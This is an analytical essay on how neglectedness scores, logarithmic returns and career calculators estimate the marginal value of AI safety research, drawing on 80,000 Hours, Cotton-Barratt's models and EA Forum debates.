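If a field's spending has grown 25% a year, its past effort equals 5 years of current spending. At 3% growth, it equals about 34 years. Two fields with the same budget can therefore have identical neglectedness scores even though their past effort differs sevenfold, a gap equivalent to 1.7 points on the neglectedness scale.

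For AI safety in 2017, the difference could have been larger. Spending had tripled in two years, growing about 73% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, past effort would have equalled only 2.4 years of current spending, or about $21 million. The annual figure would then have made AI safety look about 14 times too crowded compared with a field growing at 3% a year. So if past work is what counts, 80,000 Hours' choice of measure understated the case for AI safety by a little over two points.

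However, even for a one-off problem, annual spending is sometimes about the right measure, rather than past work. This is true when a solution brings a steady annual benefit, because the growth rate cancels out in Cotton-Barratt's formula for that case.

If a solution is useful only before some catastrophe, the relevant quantity is instead all the effort that people will have made by that deadline, because an extra dollar matters when it brings the total up to the required amount in time. Suppose the deadline is 20 years away and the two fields with equal budgets keep growing at 25% and 3%. The faster-growing field starts with a seventh of the other's past effort, but by the deadline it will have accumulated about 434 years' worth of today's spending, compared with about 62 for the other.

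(This counts a dollar spent now the same as a dollar spent in year 19. Early work could be worth more if it trains later researchers, or less if it concerns kinds of AI that nobody ends up building.)

The annual budget therefore falls between two alternatives that would change the score in opposite directions. It is a defensible compromise for a general table, but when comparing AI safety with an established field, how fast budgets are growing can matter as much as their size. 80,000 Hours partly recognises this, although its points table doesn't adjust for past or future effort. In the 2026 chapter, it tells readers to consider how long people have been working on a problem, and contrasts AI with nuclear war, which a movement has been trying to prevent since the 1950s. In the framework, it admits that it has no general way to allow for future effort and suggests considering where resources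 are heading.

### Fields with fewer than 100 people

80,000 Hours gives the most important caveat for AI safety in the same note as the logarithmic rule. It says that returns can increase, with each person achieving more than the one before, within organisations or "when an issue is still extremely small (<100 people working on it)". The 2023 edition mentioned increasing returns mainly within organisations and gave no threshold for field size.

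AI safety was below that threshold when 80,000 Hours placed it in the first tier of its recommended problems. In 2017 the organisation estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety, and the field was presumably smaller when it first wrote about the problem in 2012. Wiblin took the small number as a reason to expect rapid early progress. Given the later caveat, it could equally be a reason to expect slow progress, for example because researchers had few colleagues who could check their work or whose work they could build on.

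The possible error depends greatly on how far below 100 people a field is. Suppose, for illustration, that progress grows with the square of the number of staff up to 100 people, and logarithmically after that. At 50 people, one more person achieves half as much as at 100, but the logarithmic rule implies twice as much, so the rule exaggerates that person's contribution fourfold. At 10 people, the exaggeration is 100-fold. An error of that size adds four points, which is enough by itself to turn a tie into a gap that 80,000 Hours would be reasonably confident in.

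By 2017 AI safety probably had close enough to 100 people that the error in its score was modest. Its $9 million of funding would have paid for about 90 full-time staff at the table's rate of $100,000 per person. Recommendations from several years earlier would have been more vulnerable to this error, although the early ratings didn't use a formula that could produce a 100-fold error.

Unless it has searched thoroughly, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year. This limits neglectedness to 10 points and prevents extreme scores for tiny fields. 80,000 Hours also doubts that returns increase even in very small fields, because the first people to work on a problem find out whether it is easier than everyone thought. This is a good reason for a few people to investigate a neglected problem, but a weaker reason for many to stay, since most of what they could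 learn about its difficulty may come from the first few attempts.

If returns do increase as a field grows, joining early may also have an indirect benefit. The 21st person to join a field may achieve little directly but help it reach the size at which everyone becomes more productive. That benefit depends on others joining later, so estimating it would require forecasting recruitment as well as counting current staff.

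The exception no longer applies to AI safety as a whole. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from the equivalent of 300 full-time staff to 400. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which would give a neglectedness score of 6, but that many other risks from AI have only tens of people working on them. The tables give those smaller problems two to four more points for neglectedness, although 80,000 Hours is least sure that returns diminish in fields of that size.

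## Estimates of what one more AI safety researcher achieves

AI safety research has to succeed before somebody builds advanced AI, so its success depends on the total effort made by that deadline. Nobody knows when the deadline is. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that this uncertainty is a reason to give more attention to scenarios where AI comes early.

### Early and late arrival

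With diminishing returns, a year of work on AI safety achieves more if AI comes early, because it adds to a smaller total. Few people will have had time to work on safety by then, whereas a larger and richer field will have had decades if AI comes late.

Cotton-Barratt's model calls AI "soon" if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years of 2015, and "later" if it does so in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on either scenario is the probability p that the scenario happens, multiplied by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. For that chance the model assumes logarithmic returns, on the grounds that nobody knows how difficult the problem is. The chance is then proportional to n/r, where r is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline. The factor n allows for the fact that people who work far in advance may misjudge what will be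 useful. The comparison is therefore

value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (r_later/r_soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of the three ratios. By their medians, AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon scenario, and the later scenario would receive ten times as much total effort. So

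0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

and an extra year of work aimed at the less likely scenario was worth about three times as much.

The same reasoning applies to work that would help in both scenarios. Suppose the field will have done 1,000 researcher-years if AI comes soon and 10,000 if it comes later. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of soon and an 82% chance of later, leaving aside the chance that AI takes more than 70 years. The value of one more researcher-year is then proportional to 0.18/1,000 + 0.82/10,000, and about 69% of it comes from the soon scenario.

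This calculation assumes that extra work today doesn't change how much others do. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes instead that a field which is 1% larger now will stay 1% larger until the deadline. The value of extra work then depends on how much work people have already done on each scenario. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the later one, which gives 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, so later-focused work is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models, and concludes only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other and that there is a weak case for more work on early scenarios.

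That caution seems right. Combining the lowest estimate of each ratio in the first model would make soon-focused work worth 0.12 times as much as later-focused work. Combining the highest estimates would make it worth 153 times as much.

The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns, the tenfold difference in total effort would change the value of extra work by only a factor of 3.2, and the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable. With constant returns, the soon work would be worth a third as much as the other kind. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the logarithmic assumption was doing "quite a bit of work" in the models.

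Uncertainty about the future size of the field raises the expected value of work. Suppose total effort by the deadline, r, is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, an average of 50,500. A researcher's contribution is proportional to 1/r, and the average of 1/1,000 and 1/100,000 is about 25 times as large as 1/50,500. Almost all of the value comes from the case where total effort is only 1,000 researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt notes that the correct quantity is the average of 1/r, though the estimates above used simple ratios.

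### A calculator with three questions

The timing report compares one kind of safety work with another and doesn't say how much either achieves. Later in 2015, Daniel Dewey and Cotton-Barratt adapted its method into an interactive calculator on the Global Priorities Project's website, which estimated the probability that joining the AI safety research community would avert an existential catastrophe. (The Global Priorities Project also proposed a fuller model of marginal cost-effectiveness in AI safety, with a major part of the work going into estimating its parameters.)

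The calculator asked users for

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
- the size of the safety research community by the time those AI systems exist
- the percentage of the bad outcomes that a community twice as large would avert.

For a large community, the answers combine roughly as

chance that one person averts a catastrophe ≈ risk × share averted by doubling / size of the community

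So a user who entered a 10% risk, 1,000 researchers and a 7% gain per doubling would get 0.0007%, or about one chance in 140,000. Using the slope of the logarithmic curve would again give a figure 1.4 times higher.

Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected their answer to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. They also suggested one in 10 billion as a benchmark. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future, so someone whose estimate is much lower than the benchmark can probably find a better use for their share of that influence.

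This is a very low bar. With a 10% risk and 1,000 researchers, a gain of 0.0001% per doubling would clear it. The benchmark can rule out a career in AI safety, but clearing it doesn't show that AI safety is better than a person's other options, which may clear it just as easily.

One commenter on the EA Forum objected that the calculator had replaced one baffling question with two others: how large the risk is, and what share of it a doubled community would remove. Dewey found those questions substantially easier to have intuitions about, though that doesn't show the intuitions are accurate.

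Another commenter doubted that it was right to divide by the community's eventual size, because work done now might be the most valuable per person, and some research has to happen in sequence, however many people join near the end. One of the calculator's makers guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten, because anything that increases the field's eventual size probably increases its earlier size too. Dewey accepted that the calculator left out serial work and early researchers' influence on the field's direction. Both omissions would make it underestimate the value of joining early, but it could overestimate that value if an early researcher steered the field in a bad direction.

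### Average and marginal impact

Several later estimates divide what the whole field achieves by the number of people in it. A table posted on the EA Forum in 2022 compared the value of an AI safety career under different opinions about AI and the future. Its author supposed, for example, a 10% chance that the alignment community would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided this by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each would get credit for a 0.01% chance of averting the disaster.

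This estimate is of a researcher's average impact. A commenter pointed out that someone choosing a career needs to know the marginal impact, which is smaller than the average if returns diminish. For example, a field of 500 people would probably achieve more than half as much as a field of 1,000.

Under logarithmic returns the size of the error is easy to work out. If progress starts when the field has N₀ people and the field now has N, the total achieved is k·ln(N/N₀). The average is this total divided by N, while one more person adds k/N. So

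average impact / marginal impact = ln(N/N₀)

If returns are logarithmic and a field has grown from one person to 1,000, the average impact per person is 6.9 times the impact of one more person. If returns became logarithmic only at 100 people, and earlier work achieved nothing, the average is 2.3 times the impact of one more person.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates both the marginal and the average impact of one person's work, using simple models whose inputs are all assumed. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One model assumes that 350 people already work on AI safety and that 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns starting from a single person. Each doubling then cuts the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and one more career averts 49 microdooms. Another model assumes that the existing 350 people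 cut the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. The logarithmic model gives about the same total for those 350 people, so the 5.8-fold difference comes from comparing an average with a marginal impact. With these logarithmic returns, the average is ln 350, or about 5.9, times the marginal impact.

Researchers differ widely around the average of 286 microdooms. The model assumes that 10% of researchers account for 90% of the impact, which puts the median researcher at 31 microdooms and the 90th percentile at 269, still below the mean. The 2022 table's author argued that someone who doesn't yet know where they fall in this distribution should use the mean, as if drawing a researcher at random. A reader replied that many people can make a reasonable guess from their publications or their chances of entering a top PhD programme, in which case using the mean would be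 a mistake.

The 2022 table includes a correction, added after the comment about marginal impact, which assumes that each further person's contribution shrinks exponentially as the field grows. The rate depends on how much users think the field would lose if it were half the size. If half the field would achieve 70% as much, one more person achieves 38% as much as the average person. Later arrivals add less under exponential decay than under the logarithmic rule. In this example, doubling the field would cut the next person's contribution by more than four-fifths, whereas the logarithmic rule would cut it by half.

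The commenter had suggested a different correction, in which each doubling of cumulative effort cuts risk by a fixed percentage. If each doubling cut the remaining risk by 5% to 10%, the results would be similar to the original ones or a bit smaller. This is because a 10% cut per doubling implies that the whole field achieves far more than a 10% cut in total. Growing from one person to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, which together would remove between 40% and 65% of the risk.

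### What a career is worth in donations

Comparing research with charitable donations requires an estimate of what a researcher costs. The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group that spent January to May 2017 deciding where to give £10,000, estimated that a career at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI safety, costs between $1 million and $3 million, with a central value of $1.8 million. The group produced quantitative models of four organisations. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Lagerros and Sittler call the models "extremely speculative" and say that the team developed them in the project's last few weeks, when four of its nine members had dropped out or were about to. But they also consider the models the project's most substantial intellectual contribution. Cotton-Barratt and Dalton advised the group, so its work was not an independent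 check on the Oxford approach.

A much more detailed calculator appeared on the EA Forum in 2026. A first-year university student who was choosing between AI safety and earning money to donate built it to give a deliberately sceptical estimate. It multiplies the probability of an AI catastrophe, set at 0.75%, by the share of that risk that one career would remove.

To get that share, the student assumed that AI would arrive around 2033 ("soon" in Cotton-Barratt's terms), which left a 2029 graduate 3.6 working years. New researchers produce less than established ones, so the student counted those years as 1.7 years of average work, out of about 15,000 that the whole field would do. The student then kept only 30% of the result, because somebody else might have done much of the same work.

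The post gives the default gain as 5% per doubling of cumulative effort, but its author later described it as 7%, and the published results fit 7% better. The share of the risk removed is

0.07 × 1.7/(15,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.0011%

Multiplying by the 0.75% risk and the 30% gives a risk reduction of about 0.026 microdooms. The calculator counts 90 billion people at stake, including future generations, so this is equivalent to saving about 2,300 lives. It values each life at about $5,400, the effective cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities after allowing for the chance that advanced AI soon makes such donations redundant. That gives $12.5 million, close to the published $13.6 million. Using 5% per doubling would give $9 million. The student concluded that someone would have to donate around $5 million a year to do as much good.

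On 18 May 2026 the student added a correction. The post had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member said the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The date of 2033 came from a forecast made in 2023, not in January 2026 as the post had stated. Since other numbers might also be wrong, the student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would make the cut in risk about 33 times as large, a bigger change than any reasonable choice between 5% and 7% per doubling would make.

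### Where the gain per doubling comes from

In each of these estimates, the gain per doubling is a judgement or follows from one, rather than being derived from data on research productivity.

| Estimate | Source of the assumed gain | Size of the field | Microdooms averted by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey and Cotton-Barratt's calculator, 2015 | The user's guess for a doubling | The user's guess of its eventual size | Depends on the user |
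| EA Forum table, 2022 | A guessed 10% chance that the whole field averts disaster | 1,000, as an example | 100 on average, if disaster is otherwise certain |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, logarithmic model | An assumed total of 20 points at 100,000 people | 350 | 49 |
| Student's calculator, 2026 | A range of 5% to 10% per doubling from a forum comment | 15,000 researcher-years by about 2033 | 0.026 |

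The student's default range of 5% to 10% appears to come from the comment on the 2022 table, made four years earlier. The commenter had offered the range only as a hypothetical ("if we thought"). The student acknowledged that nobody had measured the parameter and that it had to be made up for the time being.

Keeping the same range in 2026 also meant assuming logarithmic returns a second time, because the field had grown in the meantime. 80,000 Hours had estimated its size at about 400 people, while *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents.

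The student did use one study of research output, but to estimate a different input, how productive a new graduate is compared with an average researcher. In data on Norwegian universities from 1989, the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, so the student counted a new graduate as 0.3 of an average researcher. These data measure differences between people, not how returns change as a field expands.

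*The impact you might have working on AI safety* avoids using the gain per doubling by treating the problem as a race between the people building advanced AI and the people making it safe. The user enters beliefs about when each side will finish, how likely advanced AI is to go well by default, what share of the safety work an organisation does, and how much one person speeds that organisation up. A web calculator of this kind set the last two at 5% and 1%, so a newcomer speeds up the whole field by 0.05%.

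If the safety work would otherwise take 20 years, a newcomer who stayed throughout would bring its completion forward by about four days. If advanced AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives before the work is done, finishing four days sooner would avert about 25 microdooms.

The calculator's maker set one default at 5% because about ten medium-sized organisations were doing such work and more would probably follow. The maker set the other at 1% because a new hire is only slightly better than the next candidate. One commenter thought both defaults were too high, but others had told the maker they should be higher, and the maker admitted not knowing the right values. The race model replaces a guess about the gain per doubling with a guess about how much one person speeds up the field, and both are hard to check.

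### One set of inputs and four curves

To see what the shape of returns contributes, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, 1,000 people work on preventing it, and a doubling to 2,000 would cut the risk by 7%, from 10% to 9.3%. With logarithmic returns, one more person cuts it by

0.10 × 0.07/(1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.00001

which is 0.001 percentage points, or 10 microdooms. (80,000 Hours' 2017 scores for AI risk imply about 3.)

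With constant returns, each of the next 1,000 people averts 7 microdooms. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, so that a person's contribution falls with the square of the field's size and drops to a quarter when the field doubles, the next person averts 14. The three answers are close because all the curves must produce the same 0.7-point cut over the next doubling and differ only in how much of it the earliest newcomers achieve.

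The differences become enormous when the same curves are extended to smaller or larger fields. In microdooms averted by one more person:

| People already in the field | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns | Steeper than logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 27 | 101 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 |

The choice of curve hardly changes the estimate of what one more researcher achieves today if there is already a good estimate of what the next doubling of the field would achieve. It matters a lot when the available estimate dates from when the field was ten times smaller, or when the question is whether AI safety will still be the better choice once the field has grown.

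*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also has a linear model, which gives only 10 microdooms where its logarithmic model gives 49. Most of the difference comes from the range over which the linear model's gain was set, rather than from the shape of the curves. The linear model assumes that adding 9,650 people would cut the risk by 10 points. The logarithmic model gives a cut of nearly 6 points over the same range, but much of that comes from the first few hundred people added. The two estimates would have been much closer if both models had assumed the same gain from the next doubling of the field.

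All four curves are smooth, but real progress may not be. One commenter on the 2022 table gave the example of a brilliant researcher who has almost no chance of solving the problem alone, while a whole organisation built around the same approach might solve it. Returns would then increase up to some threshold, and the gain per doubling measured on one side of the threshold would not reliably predict the gain on the other side.

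### Which inputs matter most

Each result below comes from changing one input while keeping logarithmic returns and the other inputs as before. The ranges come from values people have used in similar estimates.

| Input | Range | Microdooms averted by one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | 0.38% to 25% | 0.4 to 25 |
| People in the field | 10,000 down to 350 | 1 to 29 |
| The person's output, relative to the average | 0.05 to 0.94 | 0.5 to 9 |
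| Gain per doubling | 1% to 10% | 1.4 to 14 |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% to 100% | 3 to 10 |
| Shape of returns, for a fixed gain from the next doubling | Constant to steeper than logarithmic | 7 to 14 |

The level of risk has the widest range. The low figure is the median forecast of extinction by 2100 in a tournament of people with strong forecasting records, and the high one is Samotsvety's estimate of existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe can leave survivors, so the two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the gap comes from disagreement about AI. The range for the gain per doubling is narrower partly because few people have tried to estimate it. 80,000 Hours' figure of 1% and the forum comment's 10% are both guesses, so the true value could easily fall outside that range.

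If those inputs are all pessimistic and only people alive today count, AI safety can lose its apparent advantage even if the research is not useless. With the original inputs, 10 microdooms correspond to about 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. At $1.8 million for a career, that is around $22 per life. If the risk is 0.38% and the gain per doubling is 1%, the cost rises to about $4,100 per life, which is within GiveWell's range for its top charities. Counting future generations would restore the advantage, but whether to count them is a value judgment.

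The size of the field is easier to measure, but the count of 1,100 still relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff work on AI safety, and a commenter thought it was probably a significant underestimate. More importantly, the relevant size is the field's size at the deadline. If a field of 1,000 people grew by 21% a year, the recent rate for technical researchers, it would have 3,800 after seven years. An extra person would then avert about 2.7 microdooms instead of 10. If AI systems do most of the safety research before the deadline, counting people will overstate a newcomer's share by even more.

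The student's estimate of 0.026 microdooms is almost 400 times lower than the 10 microdooms above, although both use 7% per doubling and logarithmic returns. The lower risk accounts for a factor of 13, and the chance that somebody else would do the work accounts for a factor of 3.3. The remaining factor of about 9 arises because the higher estimate is for one more place in the field, while the student's is for a career. One more person in a field of 1,000 adds 0.1% to its effort, but a new graduate with 3.6 years until the deadline adds only 0.011%.

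All these calculations assume that safety research reduces risk. A commenter on the 2026 post believed that much past safety work had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that a doubling cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The expected gain would then fall only from 10% to 8%, but it would be zero if the two outcomes were equally likely. The commenter thought that adjusting the inputs was less important than understanding why earlier work had been harmful and how to avoid repeating it. This seems like good advice for an individual, because their choice of project can determine whether they reduce or raise risk, and they can't learn which projects to avoid from the field's average gain per doubling.

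These estimates also have many uncertain inputs, which makes them harder to trust. A donor who published a spreadsheet for comparing causes in 2016 started from a prior belief about how effective charities usually are, and let more uncertain estimates move that belief less. With this adjustment, AI safety research went from looking about 100 times as valuable as campaigning for animals to about half as valuable. The ranking reversed mainly because the donor was so uncertain about how much work AI safety would need, with a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude. For AI safety to come out ahead, that standard deviation would have had to fall to about one order of magnitude.

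In Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, by contrast, the same uncertainty reduces the value of extra work only modestly. That model takes its assumptions as given, while the donor's method also allows for the possibility that a very high estimate may result from a wrong input. The student's 0.75% shows that such errors happen, although in that case correcting the input would have raised the estimate.

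## The forum debate over neglectedness and logarithmic returns

The calculators use different values for nearly every input, but most use the same logarithmic curve. Several appeared on the EA Forum, where people have argued since at least 2017 about whether that curve and the neglectedness score based on it deserve so much trust. Critics doubt that the size of a field is good evidence of what one more person would achieve there, though few deny that crowding often lowers returns.

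### Problems that pay off only at the end

*Against neglectedness* (Cooper, 2017) starts with "clustered value" problems, where progress does little or no good until the problem is completely solved. Examples include developing a vaccine and building an AI system that would be dangerous if its design were even slightly wrong. If such a problem takes a fixed number of work-hours, somebody has to do all of them, and the first hour contributes as much as the last, so diminishing returns would be largely irrelevant.

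Political campaigns can have the same structure. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises effective altruism research for assuming diminishing returns and low-hanging fruit. On the forum, Broi gave the example of a campaign for a new law, which has very little impact until it has persuaded half of the parliament, and then has a great deal.

The best reply is that someone deciding whether to join usually doesn't know where the threshold is. As in the Oxford model of a single problem, that uncertainty makes expected returns diminish smoothly, even though the actual returns come in one sudden step. The researcher Carl Shulman made this point in a comment on *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay about how giving should change when returns increase. The reply is weaker for the parliamentary campaign, because a campaigner who can count votes knows roughly where the threshold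 is.

Even if Cooper is right that all hours count equally, so that returns don't diminish within a field, an extra person can still do more good in a smaller field. Suppose solving either of two problems would bring the same steady yearly benefit. If 100 people are working on the first problem when the solution arrives, an extra person-year brings it forward by a hundredth of a year, or 3.7 days. If 10,000 people are working on the second, an extra person-year brings its solution forward by 53 minutes.

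Cooper's other complaint is that the framework ignores how steeply returns fall in a particular field. A huge problem like global governance has more easy sub-problems than a small one like eliminating schistosomiasis, so it should take more people to use them up. Cooper suggests fitting a curve to a field's history. If progress has grown as R^D, the next unit of effort adds

(R + 1)^D − R^D

A D of 0.5 gives square-root returns, for example. Cooper admits that fitting such a curve is easier said than done.

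In response to a draft, 80,000 Hours told Cooper that solvability is an elasticity, meaning the percentage of a problem solved for each percentage increase in effort. A field where returns fall slowly should therefore get a higher solvability score as it grows. In principle, this answers the complaint that the framework ignores how quickly returns fall. But a forum post of November 2018 observed that 80,000 Hours' published solvability scores were nearly constant across problems. If assessors give almost every problem the same score, the framework does ignore this difference in practice.

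Oesterheld's *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017) had made a similar argument about the different shapes and scales of returns curves. When a reader asked about these issues, an 80,000 Hours staff member agreed that they probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but didn't think they reversed the ranking. The staff member added that, in the organisation's overall view, the gap was already smaller than the framework implied.

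In the comments on the 2018 post, a defender of neglectedness cited the economists' study, by Bloom and colleagues, as evidence that returns to research diminish. The post's author rightly replied that the study measures percentage growth, whereas an altruist cares about levels, such as the number of lives a health programme saves.

The defender had a better argument that doesn't depend on those data. There may be a few chances to save a life for $100, but there can't be trillions of dollars' worth of them, because there aren't enough people to save. So returns must fall eventually, though this doesn't show when they start to fall or how fast.

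### Rising returns at the start

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued in a January 2020 interview on its podcast that returns often rise before they fall (Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*). When he says that war between great powers is a serious risk, people ask what anyone could do about it and then lose interest. He takes this as evidence that returns follow an S-curve, in which the first people to work on a problem achieve little because they are still finding out where they can contribute.

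This led MacAskill to argue that effective altruists should follow through on AI safety because they had already built expertise and organisations for it, though he thought war might be just as important. On this argument, AI safety was a better choice than preventing war partly because it was *less* neglected, which is nearly the reverse of the usual reasoning. MacAskill also wanted significant research into which cause to build up next.

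Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached a similar view that April after looking into fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody was working on these problems, and Šimčikas had at first seen this only as an advantage. But a newcomer would have no experts to learn from, would probably have to start an organisation staffed by beginners, and would need to interest donors in a problem they had never heard of.

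Cooper applied the argument to AI safety in a July 2021 comment on that post. Cooper wrote that nobody was yet building anything like dangerous AI, so research papers only informed more research papers. If that was true, safety research may have become more productive since, because researchers can now study very capable systems directly. A newcomer might achieve more today than in 2021 even though the field is larger.

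A more recent post by Feng gives solar power as an example of rising returns. Investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more investment would still cut costs and speed up adoption, so avoiding solar because it looks crowded would be a mistake. The example seems weaker than it first appears. Cheaper panels mean that each dollar buys more electricity, but when others are spending hundreds of billions, another million dollars adds almost nothing to the experience that makes panels cheaper.

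Defenders of the neglectedness criterion reply that early work produces valuable information, even if it solves little of the problem. 80,000 Hours makes this argument, and Šimčikas accepts that the value of this information can outweigh set-up costs. As an example, one forum user said that funding research on alternative foods for a global famine would probably teach donors more than funding another literature review on a familiar topic.

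Others on the forum pointed out that information is worth more when a lot of money depends on it. A new result about mass deworming, which already receives substantial funding, could redirect more money than a first study of an obscure problem. A community that tests only new ideas and then funds those with the best first results will also fund some false positives. The reply based on the value of information is therefore strongest when a good early result would attract many other people. It applied to AI safety, which grew quickly, but it would give little support for working on a cause that others will ignore whatever the first researchers find.

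### What other funders know

The November 2018 post also discusses why a cause is neglected. Suppose all other donors share a newcomer's values and give wherever a dollar does the most good. They will move money between causes until an extra dollar does the same amount of good in every funded cause. If one cause ends up with ten times the funding of another, it is because it can use ten times as much money equally well, so the newcomer has no reason to prefer the smaller cause. Causes with no funding are worse than the rest, since donors have considered them and declined.

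Real donors are somewhere between this extreme and choosing at random. If they choose at random and returns are logarithmic, a cause with a tenth of the funding is ten times as good on average. If half of the funding difference, measured in orders of magnitude, reflects better opportunities in the larger cause, the smaller one is only about 3.2 times as good. Scoring importance and solvability separately doesn't fully correct for this, because other donors may know things about them that the scorer doesn't.

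*neglectedness is not enough* applies the same reasoning to problems in fields like international relations and economics. Academics would gain recognition for solving them, and the parties involved would benefit from using the solutions. If the problems remain unsolved despite these incentives, it is probably because they are intractable.

The best reply is to look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact. The 2018 post itself recommends this, and *Concave and convex altruism* describes a version from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which is that if someone cares about an outcome K times as much as society does, investing in it should be about K times as effective for them as other investments, all else being equal. There is some evidence of such a difference in values for existential risk. MacAskill found that probably the most common objection at his talks on the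 importance of future generations was that future people don't matter, or "why should I care?"

Other donors may also be badly informed. Cooper went through Wikipedia's list of 76 UK animal charities and counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem in animal welfare. One forum user added that a low share price usually means many experts have examined the company, whereas low funding for a charitable project may mean that almost nobody has examined it.

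These replies work better for extinction risk than for AI safety as a whole. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems reliable, so a neglected reliability problem may be one they tried to solve and found too hard.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) proposes measuring the neglectedness of solutions instead of problems. It notes that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that towards feeding people after one. A commenter who worked in biotechnology warned that measuring solutions makes it easier to overlook competition. A company making sensors from an unusual kind of molecule has few rivals if one counts only others using that molecule, but many if one counts everyone selling tests for the same purpose.

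### Estimating the marginal value directly

A forum post of October 2019 went further and argued that the neglectedness score is often unnecessary. The three factors, as 80,000 Hours defines them, together give the amount of good an extra dollar does. Anyone who can estimate that amount directly doesn't need to measure the size of the field or assume diminishing returns.

One of the post's examples comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett. Employing all the world's economists for 50 years might cost $300 billion. Spending the same amount on an anti-poverty programme that returns about $1.70 per dollar would produce roughly $500 billion of benefit. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion of extra output. If the economists' only effect was to raise the probability of that change by four percentage points, they were worth more than the programme. This calculation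 does not depend on how neglected economics is.

However, the calculation gives the average value across the whole profession, not the value of one more economist, which the neglectedness score was supposed to estimate. Deriving that value from the average requires an assumption about the shape of the returns curve.

The post accepts that the three factors are useful when nobody has a good sense of what extra money would do. A commenter thought AI safety was such a case, because they couldn't say how much good $1,000 would do there but felt somewhat better able to estimate how good a solution would be, how much doubling the effort would achieve, and how much people were already spending. Someone else replied that these questions were no easier, because both methods require a guess about how much it would cost to solve AI safety.

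The objection is convincing for bed nets, where charities can measure what they achieve. AI safety has no independent estimate of marginal value that could replace the score. The 2019 post also treats the two approaches as rivals, but even a very rough direct estimate could be a useful check on a score.

### The hundredfold range of tractability

Suppose someone says that cause A is 300 times as large as cause B, and a colleague replies that A might be 100 times less tractable. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa (2022) argues that if returns are logarithmic, the colleague's claim is much stronger than it seems.

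Kwa's argument has four steps, with tractability again measured by the gain per doubling of effort:

1. Take 10% per doubling as a baseline.
2. A problem ten times less tractable gains 1% per doubling. Ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, would solve only 10% of it. Most problems that are solvable in theory should do better than that.
3. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling. Such opportunities are rare, especially among large and neglected problems.
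4. So most problems worth considering gain between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

80,000 Hours' tables cover eight orders of magnitude for scale and six for neglectedness. If tractability covers only two, scale and neglectedness will determine the outcome of most comparisons. 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate for AI risk, 1% per doubling, is at the bottom of the tractability range.

For the second step, Kwa argues that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have had far more than a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI system Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody knows how many doublings of effort the proof took, so it doesn't test Kwa's figures.

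Kwa allows three kinds of exception. First, returns might not be logarithmic. The cost of clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, is roughly proportional to its size, so each dollar clears about the same amount. Second, a problem might be impossible to solve, as teleportation may be. Third, there might be no plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity for this reason, however valuable a solution would have been.

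AI safety may fall under the last exception. A commenter pointed out that, according to Rob Bensinger, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising way to approach the core problem. If the institute was right, AI safety could be much less tractable than 1% per doubling, and its scale and neglectedness would no longer be enough to put it ahead.

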